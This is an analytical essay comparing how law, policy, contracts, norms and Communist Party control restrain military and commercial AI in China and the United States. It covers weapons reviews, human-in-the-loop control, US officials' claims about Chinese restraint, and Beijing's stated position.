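# Legal and Ethical Restraints on Military and Commercial AI in China and the United States

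## What restrains a state's use of AI

Many officials and commentators argue that China develops and uses artificial intelligence (AI) under weaker legal and ethical restraints than the United States does. They usually add that the difference gives China an advantage, makes abuse more likely and pushes both states to drop their limits.

A restraint is a law, internal policy, contract term, professional norm or political control that limits what a state or a company may do with AI. A restraint gap is a difference between two states in how far restraints limit the same use of AI. A country can be strict about chatbots and lax about police cameras, so a comparison has to hold the use constant. It also needs a date, because China and the United States both changed their rules during 2026, and a description that was right in January may be wrong in November.

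### Kinds of restraint

The most formal restraints are statutes, which a legislature passes, and treaties, which a state accepts as obligations towards other states. Executive policy consists of rules that a president, ministry or military headquarters sets for subordinates. Contracts can also restrain use, for instance when a company sells access to an AI model on condition that the buyer does not use it to pick targets. Professional and public norms work through people who object or refuse, such as a military lawyer who advises against a strike. Political control is the power of those with authority over the user, whether an elected government or a ruling party, to allow or forbid a use without citing a rule.

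The strength of each restraint depends on what it covers, whom it binds, who can enforce it and how easily those in charge can withdraw it. For example, Directive 3000.09 sets out the policy on autonomous weapons of the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), leaves out autonomous cyber capabilities, binds only the department's own organisations and lasts only as long as the department's leaders want it to.

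A loose rule that a court can apply may restrain a state more than a strict rule that nobody can enforce. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires every member state to check whether each new weapon is legal. More than 170 states have joined, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 article whose author knew of fewer than 20 countries that carry out such checks. Others may do so in secret, but no inspector verifies this. The US Constitution's ban on "unreasonable searches" is far vaguer and contains nothing about phones, cameras or software, but a defendant can invoke it and a judge can throw out evidence from an unlawful search.

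### How each state makes its rules

In the United States, several bodies with separate powers make the rules. Congress passes statutes and controls military spending. The president signs or vetoes bills and directs the executive branch through orders and memoranda, such as NSPM-11, the 5 June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security. The Pentagon turns statutes and presidential instructions into directives for the armed forces. The fifty states can regulate companies and their own police, though Congress can override them within its powers. They have no authority over how the armed forces fight.

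Courts can set aside a statute that breaks the Constitution or an executive act that breaks a statute, but only when someone harmed by the measure sues. Secret programmes rarely lead to such lawsuits, and American judges tend to defer to the government on military matters. Court enforcement is therefore much stronger against a company or a police force than against a weapons programme. Statutes also tend to last longer than executive orders, because repealing a statute normally takes a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, while a new president can revoke a predecessor's order without Congress.

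China's rules come from bodies that all work under one political authority. Article 3 of the National People’s Congress' *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) places legislation under the leadership of the Communist Party. Beneath the Party, the National People's Congress (the national legislature) and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council, China's central government, issues administrative regulations. Its ministries and regulators issue departmental rules, and most of China's rules on commercial AI take this form. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, writes regulations for the armed forces. The Legislation Law treats these instruments differently when somebody objects to one of them:

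| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can annul it under Article 108 | Can a citizen or company recommend a review under Article 110? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | The full Congress, for laws of its Standing Committee | No |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Standing Committee | Yes |
| Departmental rule | Ministries and regulators | State Council | No |
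| Military regulation | Central Military Commission | No body named | No |

Article 117 requires the Central Military Commission to follow the Constitution and the laws when it makes regulations, but lets it set its own procedure for making them. It does not require the military to report its regulations to the Standing Committee for the record, as Article 118 requires of the National Commission of Supervision, the state's anti-corruption body.

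On paper, the law binds the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's main armed force. Article 23 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), as published by China Daily, requires the armed forces to observe the Constitution and other laws. Article 21 places them under the Party's leadership. Article 15, in the text on China Justice Observer, a portal for Chinese law, empowers the Central Military Commission to command the armed forces, choose military strategy and enact military regulations. The Commission therefore decides how the PLA fights and also writes most of the rules on how it may fight.

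The commission uses this power routinely. China Daily's *China issues regulation on military legislation* reported that Xi signed rules in 2017 for drafting and issuing military law. In January 2026, the commission issued regulations on how Party bodies in the military hold elections, according to iChongqing's *China Unveils Regulations on Party Organization Elections within Armed Forces* (2026). An older analysis, the Jamestown Foundation's *Ruling the PLA According to Law*, reports complaints from Chinese military legal officials that military law was cut off from civilian law and that "commanders think their word is law". Those complaints concern the years around Xi's 2014 legal reform programme, so they are weak evidence about the PLA today. But the Legislation Law still separates military law from civilian law, so a civilian regulator's rules for AI companies do not determine what the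 PLA may do with AI.

### The law of armed conflict and weapons reviews

Both countries' armed forces also fall under the law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, which sets rules for how states and armed groups may use force in war. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (A News, 2026) sets out the main requirements for anyone planning an attack. Distinction means telling civilians from combatants and directing attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking a target again or waiting for a street to empty.

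These rules require judgment about a particular place and moment. A truck full of shells is a lawful target on an empty road, but attacking it beside a crowded school may be a crime. Commanders can act lawfully without perfect knowledge. When the US Department of Defense updated its Law of War Manual in 2023, it affirmed that they may act quickly on good-faith assessments of the information they have. That standard is harder to apply when the information comes from software and the commander cannot tell how it was produced.

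No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, but existing law still applies to them. On 21 November 2026, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms, gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding commitments.

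A weapons review assesses whether a weapon is lawful before forces use it. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state should keep a weapon off the battlefield if its use would be prohibited in all circumstances, and attach conditions to its use if it would be prohibited only in some. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* adds that reviewers have to consider how forces expect to use a weapon as well as its design, since the same weapon can pass review for one use and fail for another.

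The treaty does not specify who must review a weapon, so either a standing committee or a single official may do it. Buchan sees a difficulty with AI under either arrangement. Developers cannot always explain why a system based on neural networks behaves as it does, so lawyers need technical help and may still struggle to interpret the test results.

China is a party to Additional Protocol I and attached a reservation or declaration, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). The United States is not a party. It signed the protocol in 1977 but decided in 1986 not to ratify it, according to the ILA American Branch (2020). President Reagan confirmed the decision publicly in 1987. A particular American worry, unrelated to weapons reviews, was that the treaty might give some non-state armed groups the same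 combatant privileges as regular soldiers.

The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, and Buchan notes that it has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The US Department of Defense (2017) explained in *U.S. Department of Defense Response to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute* that an authorised attorney must review the intended purchase of any weapon. In the Army, Navy and Air Force, this is the job of the service's Judge Advocate General, its senior uniformed lawyer, except for certain highly secret Air Force programmes. There is no single review procedure, and unlike Article 36, the policy does not specifically require a review of new methods of warfare. US legal reviews of weapons date back at least to the First World War, when the Army's lawyers gave an opinion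 that a new armour-piercing bullet was lawful.

China has the firmer obligation on paper, but the public record of actual reviews is better for the United States. Few of the treaty's members are known to carry out reviews, so China's membership does not show that the PLA does.

The American practice depends on the people who run it, and the Pentagon has been replacing them. Human Rights Watch (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had removed senior military lawyers without publicly citing misconduct and had replaced the Judge Advocates General of the Army, Navy and Air Force. It also accused him of abolishing teams that worked to limit civilian harm. Executive Functions' *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*, a critical legal commentary, adds that the new Army and Air Force appointees came from the reserves, which broke with tradition.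 Olay (2026), writing for the Pentagon's own news service, reported in *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* that Hegseth had also ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the department's legal work.

None of this repealed the written policy. In August 2026, the US Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* still listed the directives on weapons acquisition and autonomous weapons. But a secretary was able to change who interprets executive policy without asking Congress to amend the policy.

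### Human control and the loop

Debates about military AI are often about a person's place in the "loop", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has chosen or approved the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so an autonomous weapon may still have a human supervisor. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises the individual attack once the weapon is active.

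A person can hold the position these terms describe and still have little control. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, draw on studies of air defence systems, where operators may pick from a list offered by the machine or have only a short time to veto an attack. They argue that real control requires an operator to understand how the system selects targets, know the situation around it and be able to question its output. They say that operators of existing systems often can't do these things, and that repeated use has made this weaker control seem normal. Such practice can weaken a norm without any government announcing a change.

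Outsiders often cannot tell whether a weapon attacked under direct human control. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that Kargu-2 drones, which circle until they find something to strike, had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without such control. The manufacturer's chief executive replied that the drone cannot select a target and attack unless an operator pushes the button. Bode and colleagues point out that the facts are difficult to verify.

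Buchan distinguishes military AI systems that make and carry out decisions from decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence, identify targets or propose a course of action for a person to approve. Much military AI is not a weapon, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover most decision-support systems. However, an officer who approves a system's suggestions without time to check them adds little control.

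### Civilian AI in military hands

Many of these systems use technology that companies and universities built for civilian purposes. Software that finds cars in satellite images can also find military vehicles, and a language model that summarises business reports can also summarise intelligence. Armed forces that adopt such products depend on firms that are subject to laws other than those governing the military, and whose terms of sale may restrict how the products are used. Rules on commercial AI therefore affect military power even when they do not mention the armed forces.

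China's policy of military-civil fusion draws civilian firms, universities and technology into military development. The defence statute gives the policy a legal basis. Article 34 makes "civil-military integration" and priority for military products principles of the defence industry, and Article 35 directs the state to use resources from the whole of society for defence technology. Under Article 56, in China Daily's translation, citizens and organisations "provide convenience or other assistance" to the armed forces for training, readiness and operations. Bode and colleagues note that the United States has also sought to bring Silicon Valley's inventions into its weapons. It does so mainly by buying them, so contract terms matter more there.

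## The view that American restraint gives China an advantage

Some American officials and analysts believe that the United States binds its forces with rules that China would not follow, and that the difference could cost it a war. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will decide wars between great powers, because it lets a force act faster and control more weapons at once.
2. Human approval and legal review cost time.
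3. China accepts fewer of these costs than the United States does.
4. A country that bears the costs alone risks defeat by one that does not.
5. The United States should therefore shed the restraints that bring no military or moral return.

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary in the mid-2010s, gave examples of what speed and scale could mean. *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015) explains that when an electronic-warfare aircraft met an unfamiliar enemy signal, the pilot used to fly home, specialists would copy and study the signal, and a countermeasure might follow later. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was working on software that would find a countermeasure during the flight. Work also expected a single commander to direct a whole swarm of drones. By May 2017 he believed that AI would change "the nature of war" as well as the way armies wage it, according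 to Breaking Defense (2017).

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body that Congress created, made a similar forecast in its final report of March 2021. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* quoted the report's line that future warfare "will pit algorithm against algorithm". The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds* reported that Work, by then the commission's vice-chair, predicted that great powers would use AI tools as "weapons of first resort".

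Restraints can slow a military in two ways. Requiring an operator to approve an attack adds seconds during a fight. Lawyers, testers and senior officials add a longer delay before forces receive a weapon. For example, the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required senior Pentagon leaders to approve a lethal autonomous weapon when development began and again before fielding, according to NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*.

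Work thought that only people should decide to use lethal force, but he wanted machines to protect troops from attacks that move too fast for a human response. His example was Israel's Iron Dome, which determines on its own which incoming missiles will land on empty ground and does not fire at them. American policy, as he described it, already made an exception for defence, where waiting for a person would do the most harm. The remaining restraints would therefore put the United States at less of a disadvantage.

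The conclusion doesn't require removing every restraint. Testing, for instance, helps the military that does it by catching weapons that fail. Other rules might do no moral good. NSCAI thought it "neither realistic nor desirable" to require a person to approve every step of a lethal attack, partly because commanders might use unguided weapons instead and harm more civilians.

### What officials have said about China's restraint

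In his 2015 speech, Work hypothesized that authoritarian governments will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they distrust their own people. As evidence, he cited Soviet plans for a fully automated system for finding and striking targets. He noted that China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy, but he cited no Chinese decision to take people out of the loop. At a Washington Post event, he suggested another motive, which was that autonomous weapons would concentrate the power to act in the hands of a few leaders. He also said there that the United States would "not delegate lethal authority to a machine", according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*.

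Work did not think the United States had to automate to keep up. He considered its people its main advantage and expected soldiers who had grown up in a democracy to make better use of the technology. He came closer to the argument that restraint is a disadvantage when he discussed "enhanced human operations", which he distinguished from helping soldiers with wearable electronics or exoskeletons. He said that adversaries were pursuing enhancement and that the Pentagon would have to decide whether it was comfortable doing the same.

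Nand Mulchandani, acting director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made a more direct accusation in July 2020. *Can Chinese and Russian Drones Attack Without Human Approval?*, in The National Interest, quotes him telling reporters that China and Russia were developing and exporting surveillance technology and autonomous combat systems "without providing any evidence of adequate technical or ethical safeguards". A secretive military may have safeguards it does not publish, so the lack of evidence justifies suspicion but does not prove that it has none.

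NSCAI made a similar argument in 2021. It said that neither China nor Russia had published anything equivalent to Directive 3000.09, and that their procedures for autonomous weapons were "secret, if they exist at all". It also pointed to the Blowfish A3, a Chinese drone that its manufacturer, Ziyan, advertised as capable of autonomous lethal strikes. Ziyan's advertising is weak evidence that the drone can do this, and even weaker evidence that the PLA allows it.

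The commission used this comparison to oppose a global ban on autonomous weapons. It expected Chinese and Russian promises to be "empty", so a ban would mainly constrain countries that obey international law. But it did not ask the Pentagon to drop its existing rules. It judged that those rules could ensure lawful use, and it endorsed the policy that human judgment must play a part in decisions to take life.

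In July 2023, Lieutenant General Richard Moore, who oversaw plans and programmes for the US Air Force, attributed the difference to culture. He said American society was "Judeo-Christian" and had "a moral compass", but "not everybody does". Without naming a country, he said others would pursue their ends by any means and "we'll have to be ready for that", according to Defense One's *Pentagon AI more ethical than adversaries’ because of ‘Judeo-Christian society’* (2023).

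After criticism, Moore told the Washington Post that concern for AI ethics "may not be unique to our society", though he did not expect it from any potential adversary. Stars and Stripes (2023) printed his statement with a reply from Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, who said that many religious and philosophical traditions share these concerns. The argument depends on Moore's prediction about how an adversary would behave, for which he gave no evidence, and not on his religious explanation. He also said that the Air Force would not act on information from AI unless it could ensure that the information was consistent with American values, so he was not proposing to match the adversary.

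Trump administration officials have put less weight on the enemy's ethics and more on speed. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeated his plans to dismantle an acquisition system that he considered too slow and too centralised, according to GovCIO's *Pentagon Pushes AI, Autonomy, Golden Dome in Defense Plan*. On 12 January 2026, at SpaceX's Starbase launch site, he promised to break down bureaucratic barriers to military AI, The Washington Times (2026) reported. He said the Pentagon had been "running a peacetime science fair" while its adversaries ran "a wartime arms race", according to New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*.

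Hegseth came closer to the argument's conclusion than Work, Mulchandani, Moore or the commission. In his memorandum of the same day, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. Yet he also claimed that the United States was ahead of its adversaries in adopting military AI, as GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reported, which would mean that restraint had not yet put it behind them.

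### The commercial form of the argument

A similar argument about companies is that looser privacy limits may give Chinese firms more data for training AI systems. The Chinese state can then compel those firms to share their technology with the PLA or adapt it for military use, while American firms can refuse to work with the Pentagon.

Mulchandani used the privacy part of this argument to explain China's lead in facial recognition. The American military could build such systems, he said, but "our constitution and privacy laws protect the rights of U.S. citizens", so it did not invest in universal surveillance. VentureBeat reported that he still thought the United States led China in many other areas of AI. His example shows that a legal limit can hold back a technology, but not that this creates a military disadvantage, because a system for watching one's own citizens may be of little use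 against a foreign navy.

The best-known American refusal was over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied computer vision to drone targeting. About 4,500 Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Xue and Guo, in *AI Cold War with China?*, report that critics of the protest pointed to China, where harsher labour laws would have stopped employees from walking out of such a project. Xue and Guo defend the American debate. They note that another firm, Palantir, took over the contract and that Google had returned to military work by late 2022.

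Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) interviewed experts on China's military for *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Several of the experts mentioned Beijing's ability to collect data and force companies to take military contracts as advantages, though the experts disagreed about how freely it could use its citizens' data. Most also mentioned the government's ability to concentrate money on AI, which has little to do with restraint. The weaknesses they listed were corruption, a fragmented military bureaucracy and a shortage of skilled people in the PLA. Weaker rules are therefore only one possible explanation for Chinese progress, and their effect may be smaller than that of state spending.

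The commercial argument holds only if the extra data also suits military tasks. Millions of street-camera images may improve a system that recognises faces without helping one that recognises submarines. Firms that might prefer other customers would also have to do good work under compulsion.

### RAND's study for the Air Force

The US Air Force commissioned the RAND study, in which Morgan and colleagues considered, among other things, whether American self-restraint might be a disadvantage in a future conflict. They did the research between October 2017 and September 2018, long before the current generation of AI models. They interviewed 29 experts, surveyed about 2,500 people in the United States and examined Chinese and Russian writing on military AI.

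The study concluded that China and Russia "do not appear to have the same ethical concerns as the United States". However, it found no specific weakness in any of the three countries that resulted from ethical or cultural limits and that an opponent could exploit. The study limited this finding to the time it was conducted and warned that falling behind in military AI could have serious consequences.

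The researchers' evidence about China was mixed. A scholar from the PLA Navy's court system had written in 2010 that China had little legal review of new weapons, which supports the idea that it accepts fewer delays. But Chinese sources indicated that the PLA's armed ground robots needed a person's permission before taking lethal action, although the researchers could not verify this in every case. Chinese warships carried close-in defences that could probably fire without a human decision, but so did American ships with the similar Phalanx system.

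The study also gives some reason to doubt NSCAI's prediction that Chinese treaty promises would be empty. After China signed a protocol against blinding laser weapons, it stopped producing the ZM-87, a laser that could blind people permanently. It kept developing lasers that reportedly cause temporary blindness, which complied with the letter of the agreement. Morgan and colleagues found that China showed more restraint with weapons covered by treaties it had signed than with landmines and cluster munitions, for which it had signed no ban. They cautioned that autonomy would be harder to police, because a software change or the flip of a switch could turn a permitted weapon into a banned one.

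They advised the United States to keep developing military AI and to have a person authorise each use of lethal force in most cases. They also wanted some weapons to be capable of full autonomy, with an override, so that American forces could match an adversary that began using such weapons, within the law of armed conflict. The survey suggested that the public might accept this. Respondents generally objected to autonomous weapons that kill people, but were more willing to permit them if American forces were losing, especially if the enemy was already using them.

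### A strong and a modest version

The stronger version of the claim about China is that it now has no effective limits on military AI. Evidence that the PLA had delayed or rejected even one weapon on legal or ethical grounds would count against this, but the PLA publishes little that outsiders could use to check. Mulchandani and NSCAI leaned towards this version but did not quite assert it, since both spoke of missing evidence.

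The modest version of this view is that China may have limits today, but its leaders would loosen them in a crisis. Moore's remark about what an adversary would do fits this version better. Showing that the PLA has rules would not refute the claim, because the Central Military Commission could suspend most of them without asking a court or legislature.

The modest version has a different problem, because the United States might loosen its rules too. RAND assumes it could when it advises matching an enemy's autonomous weapons. American restraint would then lead to defeat only if China moved first and the United States could not catch up in time. That would depend largely on what each side had built and tested beforehand. A force loses little by keeping a ready fully autonomous mode switched off, but one that has refused to develop the mode may need years to build it.

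Most of the argument is empirical. Researchers could measure how long approvals and reviews take, and could in principle find out which limits the PLA observes. Exercises and smaller wars can offer only indirect evidence on whether speed decides a war between great powers. But the call to drop restraints that bring no moral benefit requires a value judgment. Two officials could agree on how many seconds a human check adds and how many mistaken strikes it prevents, and still disagree about whether to keep it.

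## The view that China is restrained by other means

Some scholars of Chinese military thought see China's limits on military AI as different in kind from American ones. In their view, the Communist Party insists on controlling its army, which limits how much its officers may hand over to a machine. Someone who looks in China for published directives, lawsuits and companies that refuse military work will find little, and may wrongly conclude that nothing restrains the PLA.

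### The argument from Party control

The argument begins with what the PLA teaches its soldiers. Metcalf (2022), in *The PRC considers military AI ethics*, found that the PLA treats military ethics as a political subject under the Party's guidance. PLA authors write about loyalty, selflessness and fighting ability, and rarely discuss ethics for its own sake. In 2017 the Party gave the troops the slogan "Follow the Party! Fight to win! Forge exemplary conduct!" Metcalf explains that the PLA expects a soldier who follows the Party's guidance to behave ethically as a result.

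A weapon that chooses its own targets is hard for the Party to control. The Party can train, promote, watch and punish an officer. But once an operator hands control to software, the outcome depends on the program and on conditions its designers may not have foreseen, so nobody in the chain of command can guarantee that the weapon will do what the Party wants. Metcalf wrote in 2022 that such a handover was unacceptable under PLA doctrine. He described the PLA's dilemma as "autonomy or control", because it wants the benefits of autonomous weapons while the Party demands absolute control of the PLA.

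The Party therefore has a reason to keep people in command even without a treaty or sympathy for an enemy. A drone that sank a foreign ship by mistake could start a war that China's leaders had not chosen. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, reviewed Chinese papers on military AI and found that almost all those that discussed escalation predicted that AI would make it harder to control. Experts at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned of greater "uncertainty and uncontrollability" in crises.

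The Party's motive is partly inferred from how China governs its army. None of the PLA texts on AI ethics that Metcalf examined discussed the Party, though he suggests that they may take its role for granted. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, found a similar pattern in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. When its writers defended the commander's authority over AI, they used operational language more than twenty times as often as language about Party control. Their usual reason was that a machine cannot bear responsibility for war. Lim cautions that operational arguments can still serve a political purpose.

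Whether autonomy weakens obedience is also debatable. A machine has no ambitions, cannot join a coup and will not refuse an order out of conscience. Robert Work predicted that this same distrust of subordinates would lead authoritarian governments to prefer automation. He and Metcalf may both be right, but about different systems. Party control is a reason to limit drones that pick targets while out of contact with headquarters, because they take a decision away from the Party's leaders. It is hardly a reason to limit software that helps Beijing overrule a general, since that gives the leaders more power.

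### Three principles in the Chinese debate

Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) describe *China and the Ethics of Military AI* as the first systematic mapping of China's domestic debate on the subject. Drawing on official, military and academic sources, they identify three principles that define the debate. In their account, Chinese authors argue about military AI on their own political and geopolitical terms rather than rejecting ethics, which creates both opportunities and difficulties for agreeing on international norms.

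One principle ties ethics to sovereignty, so that each state judges by its own standards rather than a universal one. Chinese diplomats have combined this idea with more universal language. Metcalf quotes a December 2021 position paper in which China asked countries to uphold "the common values of humanity" and also to observe "national or regional ethical norms". Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made a similar point about AI in general. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) quotes him as saying that cultural differences made unified guidelines both difficult to implement and "unnecessary", although he wanted countries to coordinate their standards. A state that sets its own standard can dismiss foreign criticism more easily, but it may still hold its own forces to a strict one.

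The principle of Party-led human control supports Metcalf's argument, but it also shows that "human control" can mean different things. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons usually want a person who can judge whether a particular attack is lawful. The Chinese principle requires the person in control to answer to the Party. A loyal soldier who checks and approves every strike would satisfy both requirements, but a loyal commander who releases a swarm of drones and watches it from a distant headquarters might satisfy only the Chinese one.

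Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson's remaining principle is the strategic use of ambiguity. Vague terms let China cooperate in international talks while keeping its military options open. For example, China's proposed ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons would apply only to weapons that meet five criteria at once. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, likewise found "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relationship between people and weapons. This ambiguity makes it harder to argue that China is restrained, because outsiders can rarely show that a state has kept or broken a vague promise.

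Chinese military authors disagree with each other in print. In a 2020 PLA Daily article that Metcalf translated, Wu and Qiao warned that AI could make wars easier to start and push the weaker side towards terrorism. They also feared that designers, producers and users would share the blame for a mistaken attack, which would make it hard to hold anyone responsible. A year later, the newspaper printed two opposing views on unmanned warfare. Liang expected that unmanned systems would eventually do nearly all the fighting, with few human casualties. Hong answered that people must keep the "right to fire", and cited the many civilians killed by American drones. The newspaper did not settle the argument, which Metcalf took as a sign that the PLA and the Party had not settled it either.

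### Beijing's own account

Chinese officials present their position as a matter of principle and do not attribute it to the Party's need to control the army. In the Ministry of National Defense's *国防部:共同规范发展人工智能军事应用* (2023), spokesman Wu Qian said China wanted to ensure that relevant weapon systems always remained under human control. China's 2025 submission to the United Nations, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, added that humans bear final responsibility. It also urged states to obey the law of armed conflict, reduce unintended casualties and avoid using AI to seek absolute military advantage.

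On 11 March 2026, another spokesman, Jiang Bin, applied these principles to the United States. He was answering a reporter's question about the Pentagon's reported demand that American companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI, and about American use of AI in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The Pentagon had blacklisted the AI company Anthropic after it refused to let the military use its Claude model for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare, according to Citizen Digital's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world*.

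Jiang replied that unrestricted military use of AI, and giving algorithms "the power to determine life and death", would "erode ethical restraints and accountability in wars". He also warned that people could lose control of the technology, and compared the danger to the film *The Terminator*. He said China believed that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) opened with that demand.

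The demand for human control of weapons is missing from the Chinese text. *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, from China's Ministry of National Defense, prints both versions, and the Chinese one says only that people must lead the military use of AI. The ministry had probably not dropped the demand, because Wu and the UN submission had both called for human control of weapons in Chinese. But the difference shows how loosely officials can word the commitment. Jiang also did not say which weapon systems were "relevant", or cite any regulation that requires the PLA to keep them under human control.

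His criticism of the United States had a factual basis, since the Pentagon had pressed a company to drop its limits. The dispute became public because the company could refuse openly. If the PLA made the same demand of a Chinese firm, outsiders might never hear of it, so the dispute is poor evidence that China is more restrained than the United States.

Chinese public opinion is broadly in line with the official position. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, asked Chinese respondents whether they agreed that machines must never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Agreement averaged 5.49 on a scale from 1 to 7. Yet respondents also rated the appropriateness of AI-controlled defences that destroy enemy units without human intervention at an average of 4.98 out of 7. Many people apparently support the principle but would accept exceptions. Chinese citizens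 also have few ways to make the PLA follow their opinion.

### Whom Party control protects

The main objection is that control by the Party protects the Party. A loyal commander with full control of a weapon can still order an attack that kills far too many civilians, because Party control determines who may give the order but not whether it is lawful. Nor does Party control protect Chinese citizens, because a system that always obeys the Party will also obey when the Party uses it against them. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) makes a related criticism of the global AI rules that China promotes, which emphasise sovereignty and state control but contain no commitments to rights.

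Some Chinese military authors do worry about foreign civilians. Hong's case for human control rested on the law of war, and in 2019 specialists at the PLA Academy of Military Science asked who would be accountable if an AI weapon destroyed a civilian target by mistake. But concern for civilians is a separate reason for restraint from the Party's wish to control the army. Party leaders who cared only about obedience would have no reason to reject a weapon that killed many civilians on their orders.

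Critics add that the Party can withdraw the restraint whenever it likes, because the Central Military Commission writes the PLA's rules, and that outsiders might not notice. Gerald Mako notes in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) that China reveals very little about its weapons reviews, although he says much the same of other major powers.

Defenders of the Party-control view can answer that self-interest may bind a government more reliably than principle. Leaders may drop a moral rule that works against their interests when they start to lose a war. But leaders who fear losing control of their army have the most reason to keep it under control in a crisis, when one mistaken attack could bring nuclear escalation. They have this incentive even without courts to enforce limits, and American limits on autonomous weapons also depend heavily on the will of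 the executive.

This answer is persuasive only for weapons that the Party does not trust. Metcalf expected the PLA to avoid fully autonomous systems in the near term. But he thought it would be surprising if the PLA did not field them once it was satisfied that it could control them, whatever officials had said in public. If he is right, better engineering would remove the restraint even if the Party's interests stayed the same.

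A fast enough war could also change what the Party's interests require. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association wrote in 2019 that human soldiers "remain the ultimate decision makers", but in the same paper it predicted "flash wars" with hypersonic weapons and drone swarms, in which autonomous fighting "might be the only way out". Leaders who believed that waiting for a person to decide would mean defeat might accept an unreliable weapon as the smaller risk.

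### What PLA writing can show about practice

When Metcalf wrote in 2022, the PLA had published no official policy on the ethics of military AI. It treats its plans for new technology as state secrets, and its researchers leave policy recommendations to the Party. A PLA author who worries about accountability may therefore express the worry by summarising Western scholars who share it. Metcalf found a PLA-funded study of autonomous weapons, by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, that cited only foreign publications. Readers have to guess how much such an author is warning his own army rather than describing a foreign debate.

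Newspapers give a better view of the official position. Lim searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for particular words and phrases. The number that explicitly gave a human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that increase came from the newspaper's growing coverage of AI, since articles that mentioned AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of those articles that explicitly gave a human commander final authority rose only from about 5 to 6 per cent.

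The newspaper prints nothing without official approval, so Lim treats its articles as evidence of what the PLA is willing to commit to publicly. They count against the claim that the PLA has no norm of human command, but they do not show what officers believe or what an operator may do when a target appears on the screen.

*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) draws on thousands of PLA requests to suppliers, which are closer to practice than official statements. According to Lim, it reports that the PLA is building prototypes for targeting, cyber operations and decision support. It also concludes that China's leaders do not fully trust the chain of command and may use AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. If so, the Party's distrust of its officers is giving AI a larger role in command, even as PLA Daily insists that commanders are irreplaceable.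 But a request to buy software does not show whether an officer may ignore the software's advice.

Xi's purges have worsened this tension. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. By August, the seven-member commission had only two members left, Xi and a career discipline inspector. Lim argues that frightened officers may exaggerate their units' readiness, and that AI systems relying on their reports would then give bad advice.

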